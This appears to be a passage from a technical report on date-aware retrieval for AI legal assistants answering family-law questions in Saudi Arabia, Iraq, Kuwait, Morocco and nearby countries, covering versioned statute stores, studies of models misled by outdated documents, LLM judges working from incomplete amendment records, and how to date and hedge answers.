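For a couple who went to register on 10 January 2025, only the earlier version passes, because that day falls after 1984 and before 16 March 2025, when the current version started. For a couple who went on 16 March, only the current version passes, because the earlier version's end date is not later than the as-of date. If the formula had ≤ on both sides, both versions would pass on the day of the change.

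The same test removes laws that have passed but do not apply yet. Kuwait's compulsory course before marriage should start around the end of May 2027, so the test excludes it when the question is about a January wedding. The French store includes provisions that take effect as late as 2031.

Retrieval is harder when the user gives a vague date. The Chinese system LegalSearch-R1 turns "2024" into the range from 1 January to 31 December and keeps every provision in force at any point in that range. If a Kuwaiti woman writes only that she registered her marriage "in 2025", this method keeps both versions of Article 26. The assistant then needs to ask her for the month or explain both rules.

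Sometimes the start date is uncertain. The Saudi code, for example, could have taken effect on 16, 17 or 18 June 2022. An editor can record the earliest and latest possible dates, and the system can flag any question about a date between them.

Saudi Arabia had no personal status code in force before June 2022, so no article passes the filter for earlier dates. A system that finds nothing might fall back on the nearest article or on the model's memory. To prevent this, the store can include an entry for the earlier period explaining that judges applied Sharia directly and that no numbered article governed the case.

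### Which event fixes the date

The formula is easy to apply once someone has chosen *d*, but choosing it can require legal knowledge. As de Martim (2026) explains in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, legislators may delay a law's effects past the day it enters into force or make them retroactive.

Suppose a Saudi wife filed for divorce in April 2022 and the court had not ruled by the end of June. A system that uses the filing date as *d* filters out the whole code. The right date is later, because Article 248 applies the code to unfinished lawsuits, but that article has been filtered out with the rest. One solution is to look up such clauses, called transitional provisions, before filtering, for every statute that might be relevant.

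A question about a family may also contain several dates. The mother in Baghdad might mention her wedding in 2016, her divorce in 2024 and her children's birthdays. A text pattern can find all of these dates but cannot identify which one matters. The German questions were easier because the researchers built each one around the date of the decisive facts. If a question contains no date, today's date is usually the right choice, or the planned date if someone asks about a future wedding or journey.

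De Martim also distinguishes the time when a rule has legal effect from the time when someone recorded it. Afghan courts received Decree No. 12 in January 2026, but what appears to be the same text reached the gazette between late April and June. A store that relied on the gazette would not have contained the decree in March. Once an editor adds it with a January start date, a reviewer will think the store already contained it in March. Recording the date of entry as well lets the reviewer see why the assistant gave a wrong answer that month.

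### LegalSearch-R1

In May 2026, Fan and colleagues trained LegalSearch-R1, a small model based on Qwen 2.5 7B, to put dates into its own searches. It has three tools: a web search, a page reader and a local store of all historical versions of 16 major Chinese statutes, with start and end dates for each article. The model is instructed not to answer from memory.

When it searches the store, a second model extracts any dates, article numbers and legal terms from the query. The system filters by date and then ranks the remaining articles in three ways: by exact keywords, by embeddings, and by BM25, a standard formula that rewards shared words and gives rare ones more weight. It combines the rankings with a method called reciprocal rank fusion:

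score = 3/(60 + *k*) + 2/(60 + *v*) + 1/(60 + *b*)

Here *k*, *v* and *b* are an article's positions in the keyword, embedding and BM25 rankings. An article that comes 1st, 5th and 10th scores 3/61 + 2/65 + 1/70, or about 0.094. One that comes 4th, 1st and 1st scores about 0.096 and ranks higher, even though the first article leads on keywords, which carry half the total weight. The constant 60 keeps the gaps between neighbouring positions small, so first place in one ranking cannot decide the result by itself.

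LegalSearch-R1 was trained by reinforcement learning on 3,584 questions, of which 2,104 mentioned a year. The model attempted each question eight times and earned a point for a correct answer in the required format. Training then made it more likely to repeat what it had done in its better attempts. The model earned no points for dating its searches, but the number of dated searches rose from about 100 to more than 250 per training step. On the test questions for the same seven tasks, it made 502 dated searches, while the other search systems made between 97 and 227.

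The table compares it with DeepPlanner and DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepPlanner is the same size and was trained on the same questions, but it could search only the web. DeepSeek-V3.2 is much larger and had no search. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Task | LegalSearch-R1 | DeepPlanner | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting an article as of a given date | 96.7 | 54.0 | 63.3 |
| Six other legal tasks, average | 49.1 | 36.7 | 48.4 |
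| Six professional exams, average | 63.7 | 53.9 | 66.4 |

The dated store nearly solves recitation, which is mostly copying once the system has found the right text, but it helps much less with applying the law. All three systems scored 13.3 on predicting prison terms. LegalSearch-R1 is impressive for its size, but on everything except recitation it only roughly matches a large model without retrieval.

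The inheritance dispute described earlier also raises a doubt about the filter. Fan and colleagues credit it with returning the old Inheritance Law and excluding the Civil Code of 2021. But in their printed search record, queries beginning with "2004" return two articles of the 2021 code alongside the old law. The model still chose correctly, but it had already found in an earlier web search that the rule changed in 2021. If the record is accurate, a model without that information might have applied the later articles.

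The system covers only Chinese statutes and includes no court judgments. A similar statute-only system for Iraq would miss the 2026 Court of Cassation ruling that set the age at which a child can choose where to live under the Ja'fari code.

### Finding the right article in Saudi divorce cases

A system has to find an article before it can pick the right version of it. In October 2026, Shibli and colleagues tested this first step with sixteen encoders, none specially trained for the task, on 200 synthetic Saudi divorce cases and the 381 articles of the family and evidence laws. They used the facts of each case, 265 words on average, as the search query, and counted the articles cited in the judgment, typically about five per case, as the correct results.

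The main measure was mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score over all cases. Each case scores 1 divided by the position of the highest-ranked correct article, or 0 if no correct article is in the top ten. For example, if the highest-ranked correct article is first in one case, second in another and missing from the top ten in a third, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the mean reciprocal rank is 0.5.

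| Method | Family articles | Evidence articles |
|---|---|---|
| Best encoder, both laws together | 0.849 | 0.001 |
| Same encoder, each law separately | 0.850 | 0.087 |
| Same encoder combined with BM25, each law separately | 0.744 | 0.207 |
| Case split into issues, then BM25 | 0.864 | 0.696 |

Family articles crowded evidence articles out of the top ten, but this explains only a little of the failure, since searching the evidence law alone raised the score only to 0.087. The bigger problem is probably vocabulary. A wife's account of her husband's words and messages resembles the divorce articles much more than it resembles an abstract rule about proof.

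To split a case, Gemini 3.6 Flash read the facts and listed up to five disputed issues under each law. For each issue, it wrote a guess at the rule's wording, a set of legal keywords and the likely chapter. Each of these became a separate search, and the system combined the results with the same kind of rank fusion that LegalSearch-R1 uses. The best-scoring version used BM25 on four-character pieces of words, which suits Arabic because prefixes and suffixes change the form of a word. Splitting did not always help, and with the best encoder it lowered the score on family articles from 0.850 to 0.716.

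Mean reciprocal rank counts only the first correct article, but a judge may need all five. On average, the best system put about three quarters of the cited articles in its top ten. A lawyer who relied on it would have most of the relevant law but could miss the article that decides the case. The cases are invented, and Shibli and colleagues did not test whether the gain came from splitting the cases or from rewriting them in legal language.

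The store contains one version of each law, so the study tests whether a system can find an article, but not whether the article is current. Adding older versions might expose a weakness in the splitting method. Gemini may draft a likely rule from its training data, and if the draft uses superseded wording, the search will favour the superseded article. Filtering by date before searching would prevent that.

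### A Moroccan system and a pending reform

Hrimech, Mghari and Zaz (2025) built a question-answering system for Morocco's family code, described in *Retrieval-augmented generation for Arabic legal information*. They extracted the clauses from the ministry's PDF files, dropping the headers, footers and preamble. Gemini 2.5 wrote the test questions, GPT-4o answered them, and law graduates corrected the 2,500 question-answer pairs. The encoder they chose ranked the right clause first for 95% of the questions and in the top five for 99%. These questions are much easier to match than the Saudi cases, because Gemini wrote each one from the clause that answers it.

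The answers were less reliable than the search, scoring 67% on a measure of how closely they followed the retrieved text. When a user asked what rights and duties follow once a child's paternity is established, the system mentioned only inheritance. The reference answer also includes the child's religion, bars to marriage, and the general rights and duties of parent and child.

Morocco plans to reform this code. Hespress (2026), a Moroccan news site, reported on 2 November that the justice minister, Abdellatif Ouahbi, had told parliament that the 2004 code still applied and that a bill would probably arrive within two months. Nine days later, Hespress reported that the governing majority's parliamentary groups were urging the government to hurry. On 25 November, *Code de la famille* (El Haïti, 2026) described mixed reactions to the reform, including fears of losing rights.

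The Moroccan system could follow the reform only in a limited way. Hrimech and colleagues point out that replacing the stored text updates such a system without retraining, so someone could load the new code on the day it takes effect. But this would delete the 2004 text, which courts may still need for earlier events. If someone loaded the bill early, the system would present it as law, because the stored clauses have no dates or status. Adding both to every clause would let the system store the old code, the new code and the bill together safely.

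### Fields that family law needs

Family law can have several rules for a given date, while tax law usually has one, so each family law provision in the store needs more information than its start and end dates.

| Field | Example of why the date is not enough |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | The Kurdistan Region has made its own amendments to Iraq's 1959 law |
| Religious community or chosen code | Moroccan Jews follow separate rules; an Iraqi marriage may come under the 1959 law or the Ja'fari code |
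| Nationality | In the UAE, a foreign Muslim bride needs no guardian if the law of her nationality does not require one |
| Status as draft or law | Kuwait's family court law was still a draft in November 2026 |
| Event that fixes the as-of date | Kuwait's age limit applies on the day of registration, whenever the wedding was |

For a date in December 2026, filtering by date alone returns both Iraqi rules on custody after divorce, Article 57 of the 1959 law and Article 81 of the Ja'fari code. Only the field that records the chosen code distinguishes them.

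If the user has not said which code applies, the system should ask, or supply both articles with a note on what distinguishes them, rather than filter on a guess. Lawyers disagree on whether a Sunni woman can ever come under the Ja'fari code. A system that assumed she could not would remove that code from her search, and nothing in the answer would reveal the omission. Strict filtering can also leave a model with too little information. In the German test, ChatGPT-5.2 refused 1 of the 113 questions on a single older provision when it worked from memory, but 11 or 15 with filtered retrieval, depending on the system. The paper does not explain these refusals, but a wrong date or statute in the early steps may have caused them.

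Accurate retrieval also depends on links between provisions. Article 20 of the Saudi code lets a court replace a guardian who blocks a marriage, and the 2025 regulation lets a woman apply before she has a suitor. A search that returns only Article 20 finds the correct text but misses the rule on when she can apply. An editor can link the two provisions so that the system always retrieves them together.

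### Retrieval or retraining

Training a model further on recent law could remove the need to search a store of provisions, but it can also make the model forget the older law that courts still apply to past events. Prior and colleagues review two attempts to avoid this. *ChronosLex* trains a model on legal texts in chronological order, with methods that limit forgetting. *LexTempus* leaves the original model unchanged, adds a small trainable component whenever the language of the law shifts, and selects the component that suits each question. Both improve performance as the law changes, but neither can handle a new statute until it has appeared in the training data.

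For rules that change on a particular day, retrieval is a better choice than retraining. An editor can add a decree on the day it is published and keep the version it replaces, and the user can see which text the answer is based on. An organisation that uses a commercial model usually cannot retrain it from scratch, but it can control its own store of legal texts.

Newer models are unlikely to remove the need for retrieval. Answering the French questions from memory, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 6.7% and its predecessor 7.7%, while GPT-5.5 scored 12.0%, up from 1.4% for GPT-5.4. The questions were chosen because the models failed them, so the scores don't measure general knowledge of tax law, but they show that the leading models of mid-2026 still had large gaps, nearly all of which a dated store filled.

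Training can still teach a model how to search. LegalSearch-R1 learned to include the year in its queries, which remains useful after the statutes change. A developer could similarly train a model to ask an Iraqi mother which code her marriage contract specifies, while leaving the custody ages in the store.

Retrieval cannot supply a rule that nobody has added to the store, and an outdated page there can mislead the model as easily as one in its training data. The model may also depart from the text it was given, as the Moroccan system often did.

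### Who would maintain the store

The provision in force on a given date is easy to retrieve in France because the official Légifrance service returns every version of an article with its start date, end date and status, such as in force, repealed or not yet in force. Three researchers used it to assemble 32,436 versions of tax provisions. Cymbler and colleagues list similar services in Switzerland, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg, but none in the Middle East. Prior and colleagues, however, had to rely on a private website for past German law.

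Someone would therefore have to build the history by hand from official texts:

| Country | Main official source | What an editor would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Bureau of Experts' website and the gazette | The travel rules from before 2019, and links between the code and its regulation |
| Iraq | Official gazette | Which code each provision belongs to, and court rulings on how to read it |
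| UAE | Government's published legislation | Changes in other statutes, such as the new age of majority |
| Kuwait | *Kuwait Alyoum*, the gazette | Parallel entries for the separate Ja'fari law |
| Egypt | Official gazette | The 1929 law with each later amendment worked into it |
| Morocco | Ministry's PDF files | Dates and status for every clause |
| Afghanistan | Justice ministry's gazette and Supreme Court circulars | Decrees that courts apply before the gazette carries them |

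De Martim notes that an amending law usually gives only the new wording, so an editor has to apply each change to reconstruct the full article as it stood on a past date. An amendment can also change an article's effect without changing its text. When the UAE lowered the age of majority, for example, the article on who can be a guardian kept its wording, so an automatic comparison of versions would not have flagged it. De Martim recommends leaving such cases to human judgment.

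The volume of text is manageable. The Saudi family code and its regulation together have 293 articles, most of which have had only one version. In each country, one lawyer could follow the gazette and enter changes, and a second could check them. Justice ministries are best placed to do this because they already hold the texts, but a university, a legal publisher or a legal aid group could do it too, as the private German site shows. Whoever maintains the store can test it with the questions about statute versions that Li and colleagues put to models.

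Even if Afghanistan's justice ministry published a perfect archive, an independent editor would still have to add inspectors' spoken orders from the UN mission's reports, because those orders never appear in a gazette. The entries would have no known end date, so the editor would also need to set a date for checking each one again. Otherwise, the filter would keep returning an order long after officials had stopped enforcing it.

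## Checking whether a retrieved text still applies

A date filter can discard an old rule only if someone has recorded when the rule stopped applying. Guides, news reports and legal commentary usually give only their publication date. For example, an assistant might correctly answer without searching that a 23-year-old Saudi woman can get a passport without her father's permission. If it searches and finds a 2018 guide that lists his consent as a requirement, it may repeat the guide instead.

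### How often an outdated document overturns a right answer

In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (September 2026), Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger measured how often this happens. They collected 317 reversals of official guidance: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in platform policy and 60 in software. Each comes with a question, the current and former answers, and a very short document supporting each answer.

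The model first answers without any document. If its answer is right, the researchers ask again with the outdated document in the prompt, and they count the answer as overturned if it is no longer right. They leave out questions that the model got wrong on its own, so the rate of overturned answers measures only the harm that retrieval adds.

A neutral prompt gave the document and its year without comment. A stronger prompt told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. The table gives the share of right answers that one outdated document overturned. The paper reports neutral-prompt results only for the two small models.

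| Model | Medicine, neutral | Medicine, told to follow | Law, neutral | Law, told to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 66% | 17% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 75% | 44% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 91% | – | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | – | 85% | – | 61% |

Instructing the models to follow the document clearly affected their answers in medicine. The effect was smaller in law, and the paper's tests for law alone found no significant effect for either small model. Results with that instruction partly measure obedience, because a model that follows the document is doing what the prompt asked. Results with the neutral prompt are better evidence of a fault. In law, the share of correct answers with that prompt ranged from one in six to more than two in five.

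The models had no general difficulty using documents. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the up-to-date medical document instead, the models corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong without a document, and none of their right answers became wrong. The models followed both kinds of document and did not reliably tell them apart.

A model that knows the subject well can still be misled by an outdated document. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own, but adding one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine and 12 of 46 in law. The legal sample is small, and newer models may be harder to mislead.

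*Sycophants in the Courtroom* found an even stronger effect with 1,127 multiple-choice questions on how one European Union act affects another. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 70.5% right from memory, 97.5% with the correct documents, and 14% with documents that the researchers had altered, for example by changing an effective date. The last score is below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, even though the prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading texts. The researchers designed the alterations to mislead, so the result probably overstates the danger of genuine old law, but it suggests that a model may rely on a wrong date as readily as a right one.

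### Publication dates and end dates

In their most useful experiment, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date of the question. They chose 50 reversals for which an official source showed when the old guidance had stopped applying. Each model saw the old document twice, once with a question dated before the guidance stopped applying and once with a question dated after, and chose between the old answer and the new one. A model that used the dates properly would pick the old answer for the earlier date and the new answer for the later one.

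When the only dates in the prompt were those of the document and the question, Qwen2.5 72B made this switch in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When the prompt also gave the date the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50. Llama switched in 47 when that date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table.

A publication date helps the model much less than the date a rule ended. A guide dated 2018 could describe a rule that ended in 2019 or one that still applies, so the model has to recall the reform and connect it with the guide. If the prompt contains the end date, the model only has to compare two dates. In Li and colleagues' Chinese test, leading models similarly did much better at checking a named version against a date than at recalling which version was in force.

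Experiments on the models' internal activations support this explanation. When Ahmed and colleagues copied the activations for the question's date from one version of a prompt into the other, most of the model's preference for the old or new answer carried over too. The same parts of the model also helped it compare ordinary dates and numbers. The experiments used at most 20 cases per model, all of which the model already handled correctly, so they help explain its successes more than its failures.

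An end date helped small models much less. The next table shows how much more often each model chose the old answer while the guidance applied than after it had ended. A score of 100 means the model always switched correctly, and 0 means the date made no difference.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
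| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

An operator who uses a small model to save money should therefore keep expired rules out of the prompt, unless the question concerns the past. The results for the 50 cases aren't reported separately for law, and the models chose between two answers instead of writing their own. The advice to state end dates still seems sound because the contrast is so large for the bigger models, but an operator shouldn't expect perfect accuracy in ordinary use.

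Asking a model whether a document is current is not a reliable check. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. The labelling also did little to prevent wrong answers. When a separate prompt told the model to follow the document, it gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without a document.

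Adding the current text may not solve the problem either. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built questions from facts that had changed on Wikipedia. They gave models the current date and each document's last-modified date, and told them to prefer the most recent information. Even when the search had found the current passage, adding an outdated one lowered performance by at least 20%. The models date from 2024, but a store that holds both a guide and the regulation that made it outdated can present models with the same mix of current and outdated text.

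### Ranking newer documents first

A system can also reorder its search results by date before the model reads them, which is called re-ranking. Ahmed and colleagues tested a fixed formula:

score = 0.5 × *similarity* + 0.5 × *recency* + 0.1 × *replacement*

*Similarity* measures how closely the document matches the question. *Recency* runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest. *Replacement* is 1 if the document contains explicit wording about replacing an earlier one, and 0 otherwise.

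For each question, the collection held one current document and two outdated ones. With correct dates, re-ranking lowered the share of wrong answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points across two models and two fields. In law, it fell from 64% to 54% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 70% to 61% for GPT-4o. More than half the legal answers were therefore still wrong. (These shares appear to cover all 100 legal questions, including those that the model would have got wrong without a document.)

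Without dates, the gains in law shrank to one point for Qwen and four for GPT-4o. With incorrect dates, the formula never selected the current document, which was worse than ignoring dates.

Suppose the store holds only the 2018 Saudi guide and the 2019 regulation, and a woman's question about passports has a similarity of 0.8 to the guide and 0.5 to the regulation. The guide scores 0.4 and the regulation scores 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so the regulation ranks first. If a website corrected a typing error in the guide in 2024 and the store recorded that date, the guide would become the newest document and rank first, with a score of 0.9 against 0.25 for the regulation.

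Language models that rank documents also favour newer dates, as the German study noted. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gave passages invented publication dates and found this preference in all seven models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo moved one passage by 95 places, the largest shift, but GPT-4o moved passages by about two places on average. The models are old, and the invented dates covered a century, far more than a collection on Saudi law would. The paper also points out that most web page updates make only minor changes, so a "last updated" date is weak evidence that anyone has checked the law.

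Ranking texts by recency can produce the wrong answer even when their dates are accurate. The asylum lawyer mentioned earlier needs the Saudi rule of 2018, but the formula would put the 2019 regulation first. Cymbler and colleagues call this temporal misgrounding, where the system cites the current version when the question requires an earlier or later one. An end date on the guide excludes it for questions about 2026 but keeps it available for questions about 2018.

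### Model judges and gaps in the amendment record

Some systems use a second language model as a judge to check each answer before the user sees it. The judge may receive an amendment record, a list of replaced texts, their replacements and the dates the changes took effect. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, November 2026) tested what happens when such a record has gaps.

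The researchers used 48 replacements of internet technical standards, whose publisher keeps an exact index. Each question asked which document specified something on a given date, and the answer cited one document. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and new documents. The researchers had removed sentences that stated the replacement, so the judge usually had to infer it. They credited a judge with catching an error only if it explained that a later document had replaced the one cited.

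With a complete record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup in the record would have done as well, so we learn little about the judges from this result. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning |
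|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Gemini missed 23 outdated answers and passed all of them without comment. When the researchers deleted a different selection of 24 replacements, half of them the same as before, the number of outdated answers Gemini caught fell from 22 to 4. No judge did as well as it had with the texts alone, even after the researchers changed "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true.

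A judge could also score well by objecting to every old document. To detect this, the researchers included three kinds of correct answer as controls:

- an answer that cites the new document;
- an answer that cites the old document, for a date before the new one existed;
- an answer that cites an older document which a newer one has updated but not replaced.

In a pilot, the small model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 errors but also rejected 43 of 48 answers that were correct on their date, so its catch rate alone would have overstated how well it judged answers.

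After a warning that the record omitted some replacements, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the errors it had stopped catching. But the judges also went back to wrongly rejecting answers based on documents that a newer one had only updated, not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 8 of 48 such answers with the texts alone, none with the record, and 8 with the record and the warning. The corresponding counts were 6, 0 and 6 for Gemini and 9, 4 and 7 for Claude. The record was correct about these documents, so a judge that weighed it against the texts would have had no reason to change its verdict. The warning seems to have led the judges to rely on the texts and largely ignore the record.

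It may be reasonable for a judge to trust a record if nothing suggests that it is incomplete. The judges also had no specific way to report a conflict between the record and the texts. When Shah and colleagues later added an option for this, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 errors and the other judges on three at most. The reply format therefore explains some of Gemini's failures to report conflicts, but not the other judges' results.

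### From technical standards to family law

The main lesson about incomplete records probably applies to law, but the numbers do not. The test covers only documents that a newer document replaced entirely, whereas a family law decree may change one article, or one condition within it. The four models used as judges were also older than the best models of December 2026.

Family law could be harder for a model to check than internet standards because its old and new texts often look different. The Saudi travel reform, for example, deleted an article that did not mention guardians. A model could compare the 2018 guide with that amendment and miss that the amendment had made the guide out of date. A new internet standard usually repeats much of the title and abstract of the one it replaces. Of the 15 replacements whose titles differed, GPT-5.5 caught 13 from the texts alone, Gemini caught 11,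 Claude caught 7 and Gemma caught 2.

The researchers deleted replacements at random, but in real records the most recent changes are the most likely to be missing, even if the record is official and well run. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* page of legislation.gov.uk, the British government's legislation site, editors typically need four to eight weeks to list the effects of a new law and aim to update the affected texts within three months. An operator compiling a record for Saudi Arabia or Kuwait by hand could easily take longer, and people are most likely to ask about a rule just after it changes.

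Shah and colleagues first tried their test on Indian rooftop-solar regulation, using an amendment record that an AI system had extracted from 111 legal instruments. Human reviewers disagreed with the AI-built answer key on 18 of 60 cases and found that 5 of 34 sampled links in the record did not describe a change. The researchers drew no conclusions about the judges from this attempt, but it suggests that a lawyer would need to check any amendment record a model compiled for Egypt or Iraq.

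Court rulings need a separate record of how later courts have treated them. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) describes how commercial services in common law countries employ legal editors to track whether later courts have overruled or criticised a decision. An operator who stores the Iraqi Court of Cassation's 2026 ruling on the age at which a child may choose which parent to live with needs someone to track later decisions in the same way.

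### A 2018 guide beside the 2019 regulation

Suppose an operator's document store holds a plain-language 2018 guide to Saudi guardianship and the interior minister's regulation of August 2019. If a 23-year-old woman asks about her passport in everyday words, the search may return only the guide, because its wording is closer to hers.

An official amendment record wouldn't help, because it lists laws, not guides. A lookup would correctly return "no replacement recorded", but all four judges missed more than half of the outdated citations with that wording. The operator therefore has to link the guide to the provisions it describes, so that a change to a provision also flags the guide.

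Deleting the guide would remove an account of the old rule that the asylum lawyer still needs. Labelling the whole guide as superseded would also be wrong, because a Saudi woman still needs a guardian, or a court in his place, to marry. The web vocabulary Schema.org has a field, *legislationLegalForce*, that marks a law as in force, not in force or partially in force. "Partially in force" would fit the guide best, but the label would not show which part still applies. Dividing the guide into one passage per rule, each with its own header, is safer.

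| Field | Guide's passage on passports | Regulation's passage on passports |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia |
| Rule | Women of any age need a guardian's permission | Only people under 21 need a guardian's permission |
| Started applying | Before 2018; exact date not found | By 20 August 2019; exact day unconfirmed |
| Stopped applying | By 20 August 2019; exact day unconfirmed | No end date found |
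| Related text | Replaced by the interior minister's regulation of 18 August 2019 | Replaces the earlier passport rule |
| Does not cover | Marriage; court orders against travel | Marriage; court orders against travel |
| Last checked | Date of the check and the source used | Date of the check and the source used |

Some of these fields already have standard names in Schema.org's *Legislation* type, for example the jurisdiction and the law that a text amends. The end date belongs in the prompt as well as in the database, so that the model can read it. The guide's passage could begin, "This rule stopped applying by 20 August 2019. For later dates, use the interior minister's regulation of 18 August 2019."

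The regulation's header should not read simply "in force", because the editor knows only that nobody has found a later change. The British site's page for *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Schedule 15* (2026) reports "currently no known outstanding effects" and warns that texts on the site may not be fully up to date. A Saudi header could read: "No later change found when last checked. Recent changes may be missing." It should also give the date of the check and mention any change the editor knows of but hasn't yet worked into the text. The British site's data lists such changes in a form that software can read, according to its *Limitations* page.

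Other passages in the guide need different headers. The header for the marriage passage should explain that a guardian is still required, but that Article 13 of the family code has governed this requirement since June 2022. The header for the passage on living alone should note that the 2021 change has been reported but that nobody has produced the decree.

With these headers, a large model that receives only the guide's passage has enough information to tell the 23-year-old woman that the old rule has ended. If the lawyer asks about March 2018, the same header shows that the old rule applied then.

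### Checklist for an operator

1. **Record when each rule started and stopped applying.** Keep these dates separate from the date when a page appeared or last changed, and mark any date that is unconfirmed.
2. **Put the end date and the name of the replacement in the text that the model reads.** If the model is small, also remove expired passages before it answers.
3. **Link every guide and news report to the provisions it describes.** When a provision changes, an editor should review everything linked to it.
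4. **Don't tell the model to follow documents unconditionally.** Tell it to use each rule only for dates within its validity window.
5. **Use recency only to order texts that apply on the relevant date.** Check a sample of the dates by hand first.
6. **Test each question four ways:** with no document, with the old one, with the current one, and with both. Count how many right answers the old document overturns.
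7. **Test any judge with known replacements missing from its record.** Include correct answers about past dates and about laws that a later text amended without replacing, and count the false alarms as well as the catches.

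## Writing the answer with dates, hedges and referral

An assistant can retrieve the right text and still write a poor answer. Suppose it finds the Saudi regulation of August 2019 and tells the 23-year-old woman only, "No, you don't need your father's permission." She can't tell which law the answer rests on or when anyone last checked it, and she doesn't learn that her father may still ask a court to stop her from travelling.

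### What the answer contains

A good answer has six parts, usually in this order:

1. The rule, in a sentence that answers the question she asked.
2. The legal instrument behind the rule, with its date.
3. The date on which the assistant checked the rule.
4. The facts or events that would change the answer, such as her age or a pending bill.
5. Any known gap between the written rule and what officials do.
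6. A place where she can confirm the answer.

The rule comes first because some readers will stop reading there. But when acting on the rule could get someone hurt, the danger should come before it. The woman in Herat whose husband is in Iran, for example, needs to hear about the danger before the grounds for separation.

Each hedge belongs next to the claim it qualifies. If an answer covers passports, living alone and marriage in Saudi Arabia, a note at the end that "some of this may be out of date" leaves the reader to guess which part. Only the change on living alone rests on newspaper reports, so the hedge should be in the sentence about that change.

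### Training cutoff, source date and date of the last check

Such an answer can include three dates, each supporting a different conclusion. The example below is the passport answer from Claude Opus 5, assuming the assistant searched on 5 December 2026. The cutoff comes from Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the standing instructions the company publishes for that model in its chat apps.

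| Date | Example | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Training cutoff | End of May 2026 | The model's memory lacks later changes |
| Date of the source | 18 August 2019 | Which text the rule comes from, but not whether it still applies |
| Date of the last check | 5 December 2026 | The search found no later change up to that day |

The most harmful confusion is between today's date and the date the rule was last checked. A model that sees today's date in its instructions may write "As of December 2026, the rule is..." when it is recalling text from May or earlier. A false date is worse than none, because the reader will think someone checked the rule in December and see no reason to check it herself.

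To prevent this, the software around the model can fill in the date of the check, and do so only when a search has returned a text that supports the rule. Without a search, the stamp should be something like "This comes from training data that ends around May 2026, and I haven't checked it against current law." The software should also supply the cutoff date, since models often misstate their own.

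### Estimating whether the law has changed

A cutoff six months ago matters more for Saudi guardianship than for a rule that has stood for decades. A rough estimate of the chance that an area of law has changed since the cutoff is

chance of change = 1 − e^(−*rate* × *years*)

where *rate* is the average number of changes per year and *years* is the time since the cutoff. The formula assumes that changes arrive at random at a steady rate, in which case e^(−*rate* × *years*) is the chance that none has arrived.

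Saudi guardianship law changed four times in the six years from 2019 to 2025, counting the reported change of 2021. With a gap of 18 months, *rate* × *years* is 4/6 × 1.5 = 1, and the chance of a change is about 63%. Kuwait's marriage age changed once in 41 years, so the chance of a change over the same gap is about 4%.

| Time since cutoff | Four changes in six years | One change in 41 years |
|---|---|---|
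| 6 months | 28% | 1% |
| 18 months | 63% | 4% |
| 3 years | 86% | 7% |

Kuwait also shows why the low figure offers little reassurance. In January 2025, the formula would have given a zero chance of change because the marriage age had not changed since 1984, but the government changed it two months later. Counting at least one change, even where there has been none, avoids an estimate of zero. Small chances also add up across rules. If an assistant covers 25 rules like this one and they change independently, the chance that at least one has changed within 18 months is about 60%.

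The high figure of 63% is also uncertain. It drops to 53% without the unconfirmed Saudi change of 2021, or to 56% if the count of years runs to December 2026 instead of stopping at the latest change. The figure also covers the whole area of law, so it greatly overstates the chance that the passport rule itself has changed.

Governments don't change laws at random, either. Kuwait, for example, changed the marriage age for both its family codes and repealed the leniency for honour killings on the same day. A bill before parliament, as in Egypt, is much better evidence that a law will change than the number of past changes.

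The formula also leaves out changes from before the cutoff that the model didn't learn, which is why a model gets the passport rule wrong today. The estimate can therefore help an editor decide which stored rules to recheck first, but it can't justify answering from memory. A search takes seconds, and even a 4% chance of being wrong about whether a marriage is legal is reason enough to run one.

### Whether the model's own confidence helps

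An assistant could instead hedge whenever the model's stated confidence is low, but recent studies suggest that this would miss many important errors.

In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), researchers asked GPT-6 Luna to pick the correct legal holding (a court's ruling on a point of law) and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. On items with no correct option, the model still picked a holding 60% of the time, and its confidence in those picks averaged 91%. This resembles a question about a law that changed after the model's training cutoff, where the right answer is missing from the options the model has.

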